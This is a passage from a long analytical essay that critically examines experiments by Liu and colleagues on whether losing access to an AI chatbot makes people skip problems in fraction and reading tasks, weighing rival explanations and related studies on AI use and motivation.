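The 271 people who reported asking for answers or hints averaged 0.68, which is 0.09 below the control condition and a slightly bigger gap. But that comparison is unfair because it leaves out the strongest people, those who ignored the chatbot, from the AI condition only. Because people were assigned at random, the AI condition as a whole would have averaged about 0.77 without the chatbot. If the people who ignored it would have scored 0.89 anyway, everyone else would have averaged about 0.75. The drop from 0.75 to 0.68 is again 0.07.

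Economists routinely use this kind of estimate. Contractor and Reyes had students study a topic and then take a test without AI. They found that being allowed to use AI while studying *raised* scores by 7.2 percentage points. Only about two-thirds of the students had used the ChatGPT account provided, so the estimated gain among users was larger, at 10.4 points.

The assumption that access alone has no effect could be wrong. The people who ignored the chatbot still lacked the panel of worked examples and the advice to take their time, which may have lowered their scores. Or seeing a chatbot offer help may have made some of them determined to manage without it. But there were so few of these people that the estimate barely changes. Even if the chatbot's presence explained their entire lead of 0.12 over the control condition, which is implausible, the effect among users would be (0.06 + 0.12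 × 0.12) ÷ 0.88, or about 0.08.

Dividing the skip-rate difference of 0.03 by 0.88 in the same way still gives about 0.03. The uncertainty grows in the same proportion, so the P value stays at 0.239 and the persistence result is still not statistically significant.

Nor can it separate hints from answers. If people who ignored the chatbot contributed nothing to the gap, then

0.61 × (effect of asking for answers) + 0.27 × (effect of asking for hints) = 0.06

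This is one equation with two unknowns. If asking for hints did no harm, asking for answers lowered the solve rate by about 0.10. If asking for hints and asking for answers were equally harmful, each lowered it by 0.07. If asking for hints lowered it by 0.10, asking for answers lowered it by about 0.05. The pretest scores make the first possibility more believable than the last, but random assignment alone gives no reason to prefer any of them.

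Researchers can reduce this uncertainty if they know more about their participants beforehand. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), which analyses online lessons for tutors, faced the same difficulty because asking for the AI's feedback was optional. The researchers used records of how engaged each learner was to predict who would ask, then compared people who received the feedback with people who probably would have asked for it but didn't have the option. Three fraction problems would provide little information for such a prediction. It is simpler to randomly assign the kind of help each person gets, as researchers did in the three experiments that Fan ranks as the strongest evidence.

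## The third experiment: reading comprehension

The first two experiments couldn't show whether the effect was specific to fractions. Many adults haven't done fractions since school and may give up on them more readily than on other tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment on reading comprehension, which they chose because it draws on different skills. Readers have to work out what a text means and picture what it describes.

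Switching to reading comprehension also made it less plausible that the control group's extra practice explained the results. Five reading questions are unlikely to make an adult a noticeably better reader, and no text in this experiment appeared twice.

The questions came from free practice material from the company Manhattan Review for the SAT, an American college admission test. One of the test problems is about public libraries that stop charging fines for late books. In the first text, an analyst modelled the first year of this policy in one large city and expects less income, longer waits for popular books and more work for the staff. In the second, two researchers have several years of data from dozens of library systems. They accept that the early trouble is real but find that it passes and that more people end up borrowing books.

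The question, which has four options, is how these two researchers would most likely respond to the analyst. The correct answer is that they would encourage the analyst to check whether the problems last beyond the first couple of years. One wrong option, that they would suggest a comparison with a city that kept its fines, sounds sensible but isn't their point. The previous problem, about bus lanes, has almost the same structure and the same kind of answer, so anyone who understood it was better prepared for this one.

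### The design

The researchers recruited 201 people in the United States through Prolific, paid them $3.40 each for about 13 minutes, and randomly assigned 104 to the AI condition and 97 to the control condition. Everyone first answered a simple question without help, about whether photo essays count as journalism. They then worked on five learning problems in random order, followed by three test problems in a fixed order. In the AI condition, GPT-5 had access to the texts, the question and all four options during the learning phase.

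The analysis covers 168 people, 85 in the AI condition and 83 in the control condition. The researchers excluded the other 33 because they got the first question wrong or failed an attention check. A single question with four options is a weak filter, since one in four people who guess will pass. But as in the second experiment, participants learned their condition only after answering it, so the filter should have let weak readers into both groups about equally. The exclusions removed 18 percent of the AI condition and 14 percent of the control condition, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

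As in the second experiment, the control condition had a sidebar that disappeared before the test. This one gave three general tips: read the question first, look at the surrounding sentences, and eliminate options that are wrong in one detail. Unlike the worked solutions in the earlier sidebar, these tips were new information, and only the control condition got them. The researchers again advised only participants in the control condition to take their time.

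### When a fast answer counts as a skip

Participants could again press a "skip" button. This time, the researchers also counted a problem as skipped if someone answered it in less than five seconds, because nobody could have read the texts that quickly. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* reports that adults read silently at about 252 words a minute, or 21 words in five seconds. The shortest of the three test problems has about 230 words, including about 150 in its two texts, so reading all of it at that speed would take nearly a minute.

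Testing specialists call such answers rapid guesses. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* (Welling, Zink and Gnambs, 2026) describes them as a common problem in tests that have no consequences for test takers, with reported rates from under 1 percent to nearly 20 percent. A standard way to detect them is to apply the same minimum response time to every question, as the international survey of adult skills known as PIAAC does. The weakness of this method, the paper notes, is that some questions can require more reading than others.

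A five-second limit looks reasonable here. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a common alternative, which sets the limit at 10 percent of the average time people spend on a question, up to a maximum of ten seconds. If people spent about a minute on each reading problem, this alternative limit would be six seconds.

The rule identifies only the most obvious cases, so in both conditions the skip rate probably leaves out some people who gave up. Someone who reads for fifteen seconds, loses interest and clicks any option counts as having tried. Guessing like this is easier with multiple choice than with fractions, where people had to type an answer.

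Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the skips came from the button and how many from the rule. Someone who presses "skip" openly declines to answer, while someone who clicks an option after three seconds may be trying to look cooperative. Both are signs of low effort, but the combined skip rate isn't quite the same measure as the skip rate in the fraction experiments.

### The results

After losing the chatbot, people in the AI condition again solved fewer problems and skipped more. The middle row is again what is left after subtracting the paper's two averages.

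| Share of the three test problems | AI condition | Control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (solve rate) | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Attempted but wrong | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Skipped (skip rate) | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The gap in solve rates is 0.13, or about two more problems solved for every five people (d = −0.42, 95% confidence interval −0.73 to −0.11, P = 0.007). About half of the gap comes from skipping and half from wrong answers. If the researchers scored every answer given in under five seconds as wrong, a few lucky guesses may have been marked wrong, but this could explain at most about 0.02 of the gap.

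The difference in skip rates is also statistically significant (d = 0.42, interval 0.11 to 0.72, P = 0.008). This d is larger than the first experiment's 0.25, even though the raw difference is smaller (0.07 instead of 0.09). Hardly anyone in the control condition skipped anything, so individual scores varied little, which makes d larger.

The skip rates are easier to judge as counts. The 85 people in the AI condition faced 255 test problems in total and skipped about 20 (8 percent). The 83 people in the control condition faced 249 and skipped 2 or 3 (1 percent). The published standard deviation for the control condition, 0.08, fits only if there were 3 skips, two by one person and one by another. By the same reasoning, between 11 and 15 people in the AI condition skipped at least one problem.

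The evidence on persistence in this experiment rests on only roughly a dozen people who skipped a problem in one condition and two who did in the control condition. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since a test comparing how many people skipped anything gives a P value of 0.02 or less. But if four more people in the control condition had skipped one problem each, P would have risen just above 0.05.

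The advice to participants to take their time could also have affected the skip rate, which is partly a measure of speed here. People who have just read that they should work slowly are less likely to click an option within five seconds. The second experiment gave its control condition similar advice and found hardly any difference in skipping, so the advice probably has little effect. But that experiment had no time limit, so a hasty answer didn't count as a skip.

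In both fraction experiments, people did better than the control condition while they had the chatbot. In the reading experiment, as Cramer noted in the Fast Company article, access to AI gave them no advantage in the first part. This is probably because the questions were easy. About four in five people in the control condition got all three test problems right, so a chatbot had little room to help. Many people may also have used it only lightly. If so, it is harder to attribute the later skipping to their having become used to instant answers. Liu and colleagues break down their results by type of use only for the second experiment.

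### Removing the two lowest scorers

Liu and colleagues added a check in case the exclusions had left more weak participants in the AI condition. They removed the two people in that condition with the lowest test scores, which left 83 people in each condition. The AI condition's solve rate rose to 0.78, still below the other condition's 0.89 (P = 0.018), and its skip rate fell to 0.06, still above the other condition's 0.01 (P = 0.019).

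The check shows that the result doesn't depend on those two people. A harsher check, removing the two people who skipped the most, would still have left P at about 0.02, according to a rough calculation from the published figures.

The check doesn't help correct for unequal exclusions, though. The AI condition started with seven more people, so equal headcounts don't make the two groups comparable. A difference in the share of people who stayed would matter, and the AI condition had already lost a slightly larger share than the control condition. The tips and the advice to take time, which differed between the groups throughout the learning phase, are more plausible worries. Removing people from the analysis can't correct for those differences.

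### Is it a general consequence of using AI?

Liu and colleagues conclude that reduced persistence is not an artifact of mathematical tasks "but a general consequence of AI-assisted problem solving". On their project page, they put it more broadly: "Effects generalize across domains".

The reading experiment supports the first half of that sentence, since it found more skipping with a clean filter and a task that involved no arithmetic. But "general" is a much bigger claim, because the experiments had a lot in common even though fractions and SAT questions require different skills. In each one, people on a paid research platform worked through short problems they hadn't chosen, for the same money whether they succeeded or not. They used the same chatbot and took the test immediately after losing access to it. Someone writing a job application or debugging their own program has reasons to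 continue that these participants lacked. Of the two experiments that used a pretest to choose whom to analyse, only the reading experiment found a significant difference in skipping.

Other researchers have since not always found the drop in performance, even with fractions. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, ran an experiment with 704 people in Britain, after publicly registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. They compared 137 people who practised fractions with an AI assistant and 146 who practised without one. On a later test without AI, the group that had practised with AI solved 62 percent of the problems and the other group solved 65 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but by a rough calculation the result doesn't rule out a loss as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

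Maier and colleagues' assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only when someone explicitly asked for it. Fewer than 40 percent of people ever asked, whereas 61 percent of people in Liu and colleagues' second experiment mainly asked for answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that even the small effort of asking discouraged people from getting the complete answer.

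The researchers also randomly assigned some participants to see messages about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. These people asked for fewer complete answers and did somewhat better on the test. Because of the random assignment, this is better evidence that copying does harm than comparing people who chose to copy with people who didn't. It isn't conclusive, since the messages also prompted people to reflect on what they understood, which may have helped in itself.

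Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, tested a task less like schoolwork: the final moves of the board game Othello, which the player with more discs wins. Some people had an AI assistant that would give them the best next move on request. They finished the first game with about 27 of the 64 discs, against about 22 for people playing alone. In two further games without AI, the groups were almost level. Those who had used the assistant averaged 0.25 discs more, with a confidence interval from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more, which excludes a disadvantage larger than about 0.2 standard deviations.

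This is decent evidence against a large loss in that setting, but the setting was unusual. Li and colleagues admitted only people who had shown they could write a good prompt, and required them to send the assistant at least five messages. Many of those messages contained the player's own reasoning about the board, rather than just a request for the answer.

Both studies measured how well people did without AI but not whether they gave up, so they test only half of Liu and colleagues' claim. They suggest that any loss of performance depends on the task, the assistant and how people use it. The effect on persistence may depend on these factors just as much, and nobody has shown otherwise.

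In the introduction to their paper, Liu and colleagues hedge their claims about long-term effects more than their claims about different kinds of task. They leave open what prolonged use does to people, and their warning about a generation that has lost the disposition to struggle with hard things is conditional on "if such effects accumulate" over months and years. But they state flatly that people "also stop trying", although at least 70 of the 85 people who lost the chatbot in the reading experiment skipped nothing.

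## Does skipping a problem show lost motivation? Rival explanations

Liu and colleagues scored a skipped problem as wrong, so part of each gap in solve rates comes from skipping. The paper doesn't report how large that part is, but the table below estimates it from the published averages. It subtracts each difference in skip rates from the matching difference in solve rates, and the remainder is extra wrong answers.

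| Experiment | Gap in solve rates | Extra skips | Extra wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (fractions) | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Second (fractions, with a pretest) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Third (reading) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Extra skips make up about half of the gap in solve rates in each experiment, but skipping explains less of the gap than that, because some people who skipped a problem would have got it wrong anyway. In the first experiment, people who had lost the chatbot solved 71 percent of the problems they attempted. If they had skipped no more often than the control group and solved the extra problems at the same rate, their solve rate would have been 0.63 instead of 0.57, and the gap would have narrowed from 0.16 to 0.10. The same calculation narrows the gap from 0.06 to 0.04 in the second experiment and from 0.13 to 0.07 in the third.

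Skipping accounts for about two-fifths of the lost performance, or less if people mostly skip the problems they find hardest. The rest comes from wrong answers, though some of the people who gave them may not have tried very hard.

### How large is the effect on skipping?

The second and third experiments disagree about skipping, since only the third found a significant difference. Combining them gives a better estimate than either alone. The first experiment is best left out, because its exclusion rule may have distorted the skip rates. The calculation, which again is not from the paper, gives more weight to the more precise result:

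1. A 95% confidence interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide. The standard error is therefore (0.26 + 0.07) ÷ 3.92 = 0.084 for the second experiment and (0.72 − 0.11) ÷ 3.92 = 0.156 for the third.
2. Each experiment's weight is 1 divided by its squared standard error, which gives about 141 and 41.
3. The weighted average of the two effects is (141 × 0.10 + 41 × 0.42) ÷ 182, so d is about 0.17.
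4. The standard error of that average is 1 ÷ √182 = 0.074, so the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.32.

That is a small effect by the usual convention, but statistically significant (P ≈ 0.02). Skipping was 3 and 7 percentage points higher in the two experiments. An effect of 5 points would mean one extra skipped problem for about every seven people.

This method assumes that both experiments estimate the same true effect, which is doubtful. If the true effects were equal, values of d as far apart as 0.10 and 0.42 would occur by chance only about 7 times in 100. Another standard method, which allows the true effect to differ between tasks, gives a d of about 0.23, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.54, which includes zero. Two experiments are too few to show how much the effect varies. It seems likely that losing the chatbot made people skip a little more, but it isn't certain.

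### What a skip can mean

Even if the effect is real, people may have skipped for several reasons, and a simple model helps to sort them. Suppose that someone tries a problem when

p × V > E

where p is the chance they think they have of solving it, V is how much solving it would be worth to them, and E is how much effort they expect it to take. If V is 10, p is 0.8 and E is 6, they try, because 8 is more than 6. If V drops to 7 they skip, because 5.6 is less than 6. But they would also skip if they cared exactly as much as before and p dropped to 0.5, or if E rose to 9. All three cases look the same in the data.

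Headlines about lost motivation imply that V fell. Paying everyone the same took money out of V. Liu and colleagues say it also made skipping "independent of ability", but p and E still depend on how good someone is at fractions.

The second experiment suggests that people skip more when they find the problems harder. In the control condition, people who had solved all three pretest problems skipped 5 percent of the test problems. The average for the whole condition was 7 percent, so people who had missed a pretest problem must have skipped about 9 percent. The same calculation for the AI condition gives 7 percent for people with full marks and about 13 percent for the others. In both conditions, then, the weaker participants skipped nearly twice as often. Some of them may have been careless on both the pretest and the test, but difficulty very likely explains part of the gap.

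### The two mechanisms Liu and colleagues propose

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the skipping, and neither requires people to care less about solving problems.

They first suggest that a chatbot changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that after ten minutes of getting answers within seconds, two minutes of arithmetic feels long. They compare this to hedonic adaptation, the tendency to get used to good or bad circumstances. They also think the process reinforces itself, because people who find unaided work harder are more tempted to use the chatbot again, which shifts their expectations further. In the model, E rises because the same work feels more effortful.

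The second idea is about self-knowledge. People learn what they can do by struggling with problems and sometimes succeeding. Someone who has copied every answer lacks that experience, so they may misjudge p and give up on a problem they could have solved.

Participants in the experiments didn't rate how effortful the test problems felt or predict how many they would solve. Maier and colleagues asked both questions in their British fraction experiment. On a nine-point scale, people who had practised with AI rated the mental effort of the later test at 7.77 on average, compared with 7.57 for people who had practised without it. The difference is consistent with the first idea, but it is small and not statistically significant.

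This was a weak test of the idea, though. People with AI found the practice problems almost as effortful as everyone else did (7.55 against 7.63), and they asked for the complete answer to only 18 percent of them. If the assistant hardly made the practice easier, it was unlikely to change what people thought of as normal.

Before the test, the participants also guessed how many of its six problems they would get right. Both groups underestimated their scores, by an average of 0.93 problems for people who had practised alone and 0.53 for people who had practised with AI. The gap between guess and score did not differ significantly across the study's five conditions. If anything, the people who had used AI judged themselves slightly more accurately, which is the opposite of what the second idea predicts.

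Li and colleagues found something similar with Othello. After playing two games without help, people who had earlier used the AI assistant rated their own success higher than people who had never had one (2.95 against 2.51, P = 0.007), although the two groups had played about equally well. So AI may well distort what people think of their own ability. But people who overrate their chances of solving a problem should be less likely to skip it.

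These results weaken the second idea but don't refute it. In both studies, many people did much of the thinking themselves, which may be why they felt capable afterward. Someone who had typed "answer?" twelve times might not feel capable once the chat window disappeared.

### Missed practice

A more ordinary explanation is that the control group had more practice. When they reached the repeated test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, they would expect to solve it again (high p) with little effort (low E), whereas the problem was almost new to people who had copied the answer the first time.

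If that is all that happened, people in the AI condition should have failed more test problems (by skipping them or getting them wrong) but skipped about the same proportion of the ones they failed. The published averages allow a rough check.

| Share of failed problems that people skipped | AI condition | Control condition |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 47% | 41% |
| Second experiment | 34% | 30% |
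| Third experiment | 33% | 9% |

In the fraction experiments, the shares are close. We would expect most of the extra skipping even if people in both conditions were equally willing to try, as long as those who had lost the chatbot found more of the problems too hard. This can't prove that they were equally willing, because skipping a problem they could have solved also adds to the failures. But it does make the skip rates in those experiments no better evidence of lost motivation than of lost practice.

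In the third experiment, by contrast, which tested reading, people in the AI condition skipped a third of the problems they failed, compared with about a tenth in the control condition. Practice is also a weak explanation for a difference in reading. This experiment is therefore the paper's best evidence for a change in willingness to try, although the evidence comes from roughly a dozen people who skipped.

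Maier and colleagues removed one source of the practice advantage by giving every test problem new numbers. They found no significant gap, which fits the view that repeated problems helped the control condition in Liu and colleagues' experiments. But Maier and colleagues' assistant also gave away fewer answers, so the new numbers may not explain the smaller gap.

### Pen, paper and a change of routine

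In the second experiment, the researchers urged only the control group to use pen and paper. Someone who has written out fractions for eleven problems can do the twelfth the same way, but someone who has been typing into a chat window may have nothing to write with. They would then have to do three steps in their head, get up to find a pen, or press "skip".

This probably happened to some people, but it can't explain much of the skipping. The difference in skip rates was larger in the first experiment, where no one's instructions mentioned pen and paper. If the advice were the main cause, the difference should have been larger in the second experiment.

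Switching from one way of working to another might matter more. People in the control condition did arithmetic throughout, while many in the AI condition had been asking questions and reading replies, and suddenly had to do arithmetic in the test. The control condition's sidebar in the later experiments doesn't solve this problem, because losing a panel of tips doesn't change how anyone works. People in the control condition would have had to switch too if they had spent the learning phase on another activity, such as marking someone else's answers.

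An effect of this kind should fade quickly as people get used to the new routine. Three test problems leave little time for that, so the experiments may have measured people's performance when the effect was strongest.

### Annoyance at losing the chatbot

Participants may also have skipped problems because they resented losing the chatbot. The researchers had encouraged those in the AI condition to use it, then took it away once they had got used to it. A person who thinks "fine, then I won't bother" has lost motivation in a sense, but only because the chatbot was removed. That feeling might pass in minutes and have nothing to do with how AI affects people who can keep using it.

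The instructions warned that ChatGPT wouldn't always be available, which should have made losing it less surprising. But the warning may not have helped people who forgot it or expected the chatbot to come back for the next problem.

Other experiments suggest that losing an AI assistant doesn't always discourage people. Li and colleagues' Othello players kept up with the control group after their assistant disappeared, and had a higher opinion of their own play. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people diagnosed the cause of a problem with or without an AI assistant, then answered follow-up questions without one. The researchers found no evidence that earlier AI use hurt those answers, and people with less education who had used the assistant did modestly better. But the questions were about the task they had just finished,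 so participants could draw on what the assistant had told them and didn't have to start a new problem alone.

None of these researchers counted how often people gave up. People can play Othello reasonably well while annoyed, so the results make annoyance a less likely explanation but don't rule it out.

### An answer key might do the same

*Skinner's AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, argues that the study is about rewards and has little to do with AI. It compares the chatbot to the apparatus in the psychologist B. F. Skinner's conditioning experiments. A rat that gets food whenever it presses a lever soon presses it often (reinforcement), and when the food stops coming, the rat eventually stops pressing (extinction). According to the post, participants got a reliable reward for typing a request, and they skipped problems and gave wrong answers because the researchers took that reward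 away.

The critic adds that people outside the laboratory don't use AI under such conditions, because real chatbots vary in quality, aren't preloaded with every answer, and aren't taken away by an experimenter halfway through a task. The critic considers long-term studies, such as the research on doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI, a better guide to what people lose. The critic also accepts Liu and colleagues' idea that expectations shift, but describes the shift as the beginning of dependence.

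Liu and colleagues could reply that this dispute is largely about names. The finding that people give up more often after losing a reliable source of answers would hold whether we call it withdrawal or reduced persistence. People do lose access to chatbots in ordinary life, for example in an exam or a job interview. GPT-5 could have solved these fraction problems anyway, so participants would have noticed little difference when the answers were loaded in advance. The critic overlooks the instructions in saying that the chatbot disappeared with "no warning".

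The conditioning theory also doesn't fit as neatly as the critic suggests. The chatbot rewarded people for asking it questions, so extinction should make them stop asking, which they had to do anyway once the chat window was gone. It isn't obvious why they should also stop doing arithmetic, which the chatbot had never rewarded. To explain that, the critic has to add a step, perhaps that losing the reward frustrates people, who then give up on whatever comes next. With that step added, the theory is much the same as the annoyance explanation.

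The critic has a stronger case about what caused the effect, because no group was given a plain answer key to compare with the chatbot. If such a group had skipped problems just as often, the lesson would be about easy answers in general, which teachers worried about long before chatbots existed. Chatbots would still matter, because they give people easy answers to nearly everything. But a title such as "AI Assistance Reduces Persistence" would then name only one example of the cause.

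### When giving up is good judgment

Liu and colleagues count skipping as a failure, but other researchers have treated almost the same behaviour as a virtue. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately chose details that their chatbot nearly always got wrong.

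In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for people who could ask the chatbot. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. Across the groups with no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5 percent of the questions right, compared with 9.2 percent for people with it. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average was about 30 without AI and 76 with it.

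Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50 percent sure. In the experiment that reminded people of this rule at every question, people without AI declined 41 percent of the time and people with AI 8 percent. Based on the published averages, people without AI would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions and people with AI about 36 cents, while anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

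Marcoccia and colleagues measured all this while people could see the AI's advice, so their results don't show what happens once the advice is removed. They do show that people can give more answers while using worse judgment. The important difference between the two studies is whether more effort would have helped. Nobody can work out the colour of a football shirt by thinking harder, but most people can work out 3/4 ÷ 1/2 if they remember the method.

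For someone who has forgotten the method, though, the fraction problem is much like the film question. The instructions told participants not to use Google or other AI tools, so they had no permitted way to look up the rule. Pressing "skip" was a way to admit that they didn't know. Someone who typed a random fraction instead would have counted as persistent, and neither person would have lost money.

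The 37 people who ignored the chatbot in the second fraction experiment may have skipped sensibly. They skipped 7 percent of the test problems and got only about 4 percent wrong, so they solved nearly every problem they attempted and skipped most of the ones they didn't solve. That is roughly eight skips and four or five wrong answers, so the difference could easily be chance. But they were the most successful people in the experiment, and they skipped as often as people in the control condition.

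Knowing how long people spent on a problem before skipping it would help to tell these cases apart. The skip rate counts someone who works at a problem for three minutes, gets nowhere and moves on the same as someone who skips it after two seconds, though only the first has persisted by any ordinary standard.

### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Many of these explanations predict the same result when people who lost a chatbot are compared with people who never had one. Other comparisons could help distinguish them, and most would need only small changes to the existing design.

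| Change to the experiment | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| A group that does an unrelated task during the learning phase | Whether the chatbot did harm or the control condition simply gained from practice |
| A group with a button that reveals the answer | Whether the effect is specific to AI |
| Random assignment to a chatbot that gives only hints | Whether getting complete answers is what matters |
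| A short break before the test for everyone | Whether annoyance or the change of routine explains the skipping |
| Payment for each correct answer | Whether people skip because they can't solve a problem or because they don't want to |
| Ratings of expected effort and chance of success before each test problem | Whether either of Liu and colleagues' two mechanisms is at work |
| A test a day or a week later | Whether the effect lasts |

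The group with the unrelated task may be the most useful addition. Its members would take the pretest, spend ten minutes on word puzzles and then attempt the three fraction problems, without having used a chatbot or practiced. If they skip as many problems as people who used the chatbot, missed practice is enough to explain the result, and the chatbot hasn't made anyone less persistent. If they skip fewer, the chatbot has had an effect that missed practice can't explain.

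The results of offering payment would need more careful interpretation. If a bonus of 20 cents per correct answer closed the gap in skip rates, people in the AI condition must have been able to continue but unwilling to do so without the bonus. If the gap remained, that would suggest they were less able to solve the problems. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, money changed how often people declined to answer by only a few percentage points, so a small bonus might not be enough to distinguish between these explanations.

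A delayed test would separate the explanations because their effects should wear off at different rates. Annoyance and the disruption from changing routine should fade by the next day. Missed practice should still matter, because people who never worked through the problems have no experience with them to draw on. People's shifted sense of how long a task should take might return to normal overnight, or it might persist if they keep using chatbots at home. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days, and call for experiments that follow people over several sessions.

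Such experiments would need to be large. If the true effect on skipping is a d of 0.17, researchers need about 540 people per group for an 80 percent chance of a significant result, and the second experiment had about 290 per group. Five groups would require about 2,700 people, more than twice as many as Liu and colleagues recruited for all three of their experiments. At about $3 a person, paying them would cost roughly $8,000 before the platform's fees.

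## Experiments that asked people about their motivation

Liu and colleagues treated skipped problems as a sign of lower motivation, but they didn't ask participants how motivated they felt. Other researchers have asked. In 2025, Suqing Wu and four colleagues published *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* in Scientific Reports. They found that people who had used ChatGPT for one task felt less interested and more bored when they did the next task alone.

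### ChatGPT first, then alone

Wu and colleagues ran four experiments with more than 3,500 participants in total. The tasks were ordinary office work, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review for a subordinate. Some participants used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second without it, while others did both without help (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, Fortune). The two tasks were different, so someone might write a performance review with ChatGPT and then brainstorm ideas alone.

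After each of the two tasks, participants rated how much control they had felt and how motivated and bored they were, according to Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?* (2025). The researchers could then see how each person's ratings changed from the first task to the second.

Wu and colleagues summarised the results in a Harvard Business Review article, *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*. ChatGPT improved people's work, making performance reviews longer and more analytical and emails warmer. But when people moved on to the solo task, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11 percent and their boredom rose by 20 percent. The ratings of people who had worked alone throughout stayed fairly steady.

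Percentage changes in a rating are hard to interpret because they depend on how the scale is numbered and where the ratings start. For example, on a scale from 1 to 7, a drop in interest from 5.0 to 4.45 would be about half a point, or 11 percent. If the same seven answers were numbered from 0 to 6, that drop would be from 4.0 to 3.45, or 14 percent. Boredom usually starts lower, so a similar change is a larger percentage. A rise from 2.5 to 3.0 would also be half a point, but 20 percent. The two headline figures may therefore describe changes of about the same size, and neither means that people lost most of their interest.

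### Was it a contrast effect?

Motivation dropped when people went back to working alone, but their sense of control was lower while they used ChatGPT and recovered afterwards. This pattern doesn't fit well with one explanation Wu and colleagues offer, that AI weakens people's connection to a task by making them feel less in charge. If a loss of control were directly responsible, motivation should have recovered along with control.

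They also suggest that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most interesting, and that people notice a "sharp contrast" when they return to solo work. But if ChatGPT had made the first task dull, the second should have seemed more interesting. A contrast in effort fits the results better. After a chatbot has drafted a performance review in seconds, thinking up ideas alone may feel tedious, even if it would have felt fine to someone who had written the review unaided. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long work should take.

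An average drop of 11 percent isn't enough to tell whether the chatbot left people less motivated than they would otherwise have been. Suppose people who never use AI rate their interest at 5.0 after both tasks. If people who start with ChatGPT go from 5.0 to 4.45, using it has made the solo task less interesting. If they go from 5.6 to 5.0, ChatGPT made the first task more interesting and didn't change their interest in the second. Both drops are about 11 percent, so we need to compare the two groups' ratings of the second task.

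Dataconomy also reports that people's sense of control and motivation fell when they worked alone first and then with AI. If that is right, the contrast between easy and hard work can't fully explain the drop in motivation, because getting help after working alone should have felt like a relief. Switching between ways of working may be unpleasant in itself, or AI may make a task less absorbing and losing AI may make the next task more tiring. Dataconomy's article is only a brief news summary, so this result is a reason for caution about the contrast explanation but not enough to reject it.

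### Copying and collaborating

A later experiment compared groups after the second task. Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and two colleagues published it in Scientific Reports in 2026, and Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes the design. The team recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management, and gave them writing tasks like those in their jobs. For the first task, the researchers told some to write without AI, some to use it to work through their own ideas, and some to copy and paste its answer. Everyone then did a second task without AI. The session took 20 to 30 minutes.

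After the first task, people who copied rated their enjoyment and their satisfaction with the result up to 29 percent higher than people who wrote unaided did. Both ratings dropped sharply after the second task, and satisfaction was then 21 percent lower than in the group that had never used AI.

This looks like a real contrast effect, because people who had used AI first finished the solo task less satisfied than people who had done the same amount of work without it. However, the question was about satisfaction with the result. Someone who has just submitted a chatbot's polished paragraph may notice that their own is clumsier, and could be disappointed with it but still willing to write more.

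Copying also lowered people's sense that the work was theirs by nearly 20 percent, and their confidence and sense of meaning by nearly 10 percent. Confidence and sense of meaning were still lower after the solo task. People who had worked through their own ideas with the AI gave ratings similar to those of people who wrote without it, and their satisfaction held up better when they no longer had the AI.

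The researchers assigned participants to copy or collaborate, so this is stronger evidence about types of use than the comparison between hints and answers in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, where participants chose for themselves. But people told to paste in an AI's answer might feel unnecessary, while an employee who chooses to do so to save ten minutes on a routine email might feel clever.

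Yin told Penn State that the initial burst of enjoyment "makes an employee reluctant to do the task manually". The experiment can't confirm this, because everyone had to do the second task by hand. People reported feeling worse about that task, but they couldn't show reluctance by giving up.

### Do people enjoy working with AI?

Other experiments also suggest that people often enjoy a task more while they have AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, the trial at Middlebury College, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much they had enjoyed studying an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay about it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating was 5.22 among students without AI and 0.58 points higher among those who could use it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.063). Students with AI felt no more skilled or effective than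 the rest.

The students gave these ratings right after the part with AI. A week later they all wrote another essay without it, but Contractor and Reyes didn't ask about enjoyment again, so their result doesn't conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding. People could enjoy working with AI and still find the next solo task boring. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a review of many studies, also lists classroom studies in which students who used AI tools reported more motivation.

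People don't always enjoy being helped, though. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026), which examined ways of dividing writing between people and AI, warns that giving people a passive role in the early, creative stage can make them less satisfied, and that stronger writers may mind more. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who copied were more satisfied at first. The difference may depend on whether people see the task as a chore or a chance to be creative.

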